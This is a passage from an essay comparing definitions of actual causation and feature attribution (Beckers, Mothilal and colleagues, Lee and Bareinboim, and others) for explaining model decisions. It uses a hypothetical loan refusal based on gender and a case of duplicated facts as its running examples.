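- *Weakly sufficient* features guarantee it if nobody intervenes on anything else. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 lead to savings of 40,000, which is enough.
- *Directly sufficient* features guarantee it whatever happens to the other variables, as savings of 45,001 do.
- *Strongly sufficient* features guarantee it as long as nobody interferes with a named group of variables in between.

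An applicant who hears only that their income and deposit are sufficient might spend 20,000 of their savings, and the bank would then refuse the loan. A strongly sufficient explanation also includes the condition that they not spend those savings. An actual cause is, roughly, a feature value that is part of a strongly sufficient explanation with nothing superfluous in it, where at least one other value of that feature would not have made the explanation better.

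On this account, each copy of a repeated fact is a cause because each is directly sufficient for the answer. Being a woman is directly sufficient for the bank to refuse Alice a loan, while bad credit is only weakly sufficient. Nobody with bad credit gets a loan, but bad credit leads to a refusal through F, and it does not determine F unless the bank runs a check. Alice's gender is therefore a cause of the refusal and her credit is not. The reverse is true under the bank's second program.

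Beckers also shows that very different notions of explanation and cause become indistinguishable if no feature affects another. People usually assume this about pixels, so the choice of definition matters less for images than for loan applications.

### Grades of necessity and sufficiency

In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) grade a feature on necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how often the feature's value is a cause of the answer, among situations that have both that value and that answer. Sufficiency is the share of situations in which setting the feature to that value produces the answer. For methods that search for small changes to an input, they use the but-for test to identify causes.

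Their example is a model that answers "yes" if 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c is at least 0.5, where each feature is 0 or 1. When all three features are 1, only a passes the but-for test, and no feature is enough on its own to produce a "yes". If all eight combinations of feature values are equally likely, a has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 3/4, while b and c score 1/2 on both.

The same calculation gives each copy of a repeated fact a necessity of 1/2 and a sufficiency of 1. Alice's gender and credit each get the same grades under either bank program, because the grades depend only on inputs and outputs.

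The grades are more useful for checking popular methods. On two datasets about income and credit, Mothilal and colleagues found more ways to change the prediction by editing features outside the top three of LIME or SHAP than by editing any of those three. This may be partly because so many features lie outside the top three. For a hospital-admission model with more than 200 features, LIME ranked patients' complaints highest, SHAP ranked demographic details highest, and a method based on small changes ranked triage information highest. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature altered the prediction more often than changing its first.

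David Watson, Limor Gultchin and colleagues developed a related method that starts from a causal structure over the features. According to Urbaniak and colleagues, it returns minimal sufficient explanations and ranks the necessary features. Beckers classes the sufficiency it uses as the weak kind. By that standard, either copy is enough for the answer, and either gender or bad credit is enough for the refusal, so this method also cannot identify what the bank looked at.

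### Causes without an absent cause

The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther define causation without asking what would have happened if the cause had been absent. Their basic idea is to keep all the equations but withhold enough facts to leave the effect undecided. An event is then a cause if adding it back determines that the effect occurs.

With both copies withheld, adding either one settles that the model answers 92, so each is a cause. In Alice's case, adding "woman" settles the refusal. Adding "bad credit" also settles it if we can argue by cases, since a man would fail the check and a woman would be refused before reaching it. We need a further rule to exclude credit, such as allowing inference to run only forward, one equation at a time. Bad credit alone does not determine F, so the inference stops there and gender is the only cause left.

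Lee and Bareinboim keep the counterfactual test but change which variables a tester may alter alongside the candidate. The tester may alter only variables that the change to the candidate does not affect, but may give them values they did not actually have. Suppose a sentence and a chart in a document contain the same information. Covering the chart does not change the sentence, so the tester may delete the sentence too. Covering the chart then loses the answer, which makes the chart a full cause, and the same reasoning makes the sentence one. As noted earlier, under their definition gender is the cause of Alice's refusal when the model includes F. If the model contains only gender, credit and the decision, gender and credit are both causes.

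### Computing time, causal models and free choices

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. One run of the model confirms a proposed witness, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If the proposed cause is a set of several variables, the tester must also show that no smaller part of the set would suffice.

Lee and Bareinboim prove that their test runs in time polynomial in the number of variables if each variable has few direct causes and the causal chains are short. For systems that exceed those limits, such as large neural networks, they prove only that a polynomial amount of memory is enough.

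The proposals that separate Alice's gender from her credit also need a causal model that includes the steps in between. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of this model but concedes that full causal models are notoriously hard to obtain. Mothilal and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that features are independent, and leave dependent features to later work. Averaging over witnesses requires the probabilities as well as the equations. Urbaniak and colleagues warn that if either is wrong, the scores will be wrong too, and users won't be able to detect the error from the scores alone.

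The same paper acknowledges that it leaves much to the analyst, who may have no principled basis for choosing the distributions. It recommends starting with single features and checking whether the ranking changes as the sets grow. In Alice's case, the ranking holds, with gender still ahead, but credit's share rises from zero to 1/3.

### Whether examples can decide

| Account | Two copies of a fact | Alice's refusal |
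|---|---|---|
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Only the pair is a cause | Gender |
| Urbaniak and colleagues | Equal scores | Gender ahead of credit |
| Beckers | Each is a cause | Gender |
| Mothilal and colleagues | Equal grades | Equal grades |
| Watson, Gultchin and colleagues | Each is sufficient | Each is sufficient |
| Andreas and Günther | Each is a cause | Gender, with a further rule |
| Lee and Bareinboim | Each is a cause | Gender |

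After decades of work, the definitions still disagree about cases with two inputs, including the standard examples. According to Lee and Bareinboim, the Halpern-Pearl definitions wrongly count a switch between two equivalent circuits as a cause. A 2018 definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens correctly excludes the switch, but it doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle breaking. Beckers's 2021 revision counts Suzy's throw, but it also counts the switch. Lee and Bareinboim's definition gives the expected verdict on all of these, but "expected" means only that the verdict matches what most philosophers find intuitive.

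Clark Glymour and colleagues argued in 2010 that this method cannot settle the matter, because philosophers generalize from a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and cases with more causes produce new puzzles. They also saw little reason to treat philosophers' reactions as authoritative, and little psychological evidence about whether other people share them. They left open that a correct account exists. Alice's case supports their doubts about the method, since Urbaniak and colleagues require that her credit get some responsibility, at least when the bank occasionally checks women, while several of the other accounts give it none.

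One way to choose a definition is by its purpose. Suppose two publishers each supply a copy of the same outdated figure, and a developer wants to stop the model from repeating it. Correcting only one copy won't do that, so it is more useful to treat the pair as the cause. If the purpose is instead to hold the publishers responsible, a definition that counts each copy as a cause fits better, because treating only the pair as the cause would let each publisher blame the other.

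An applicant who contests a refusal may want to know both what would get them the loan and whether the bank acted on a forbidden ground. The first requires changes that a real household could make, such as raising savings to 45,001, while the second requires an account of the procedure's internal workings. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore object to explanation methods that always omit features the applicant cannot change, because such methods would help applicants satisfy the bank's rules while hiding the fact that the rules exclude women.

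Assigning blame may also require a definition that allows degrees. In an example from the same paper, a man drops a lit match far from a gas station, and it sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pumps. Under a definition that needs only one witness, he counts the same as someone who drops a match beside a pump. An average can give less weight to the freak circumstances, which is closer to how people assign blame.

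Choosing a definition by its use answers Glymour and colleagues best where that use provides a test. The developer can correct both copies and run the model again, and the applicant can resubmit the form. Blame has no comparable test. No matter how often we run the bank's program, we will not learn whether Alice's bad credit deserves a small share of the responsibility or none.
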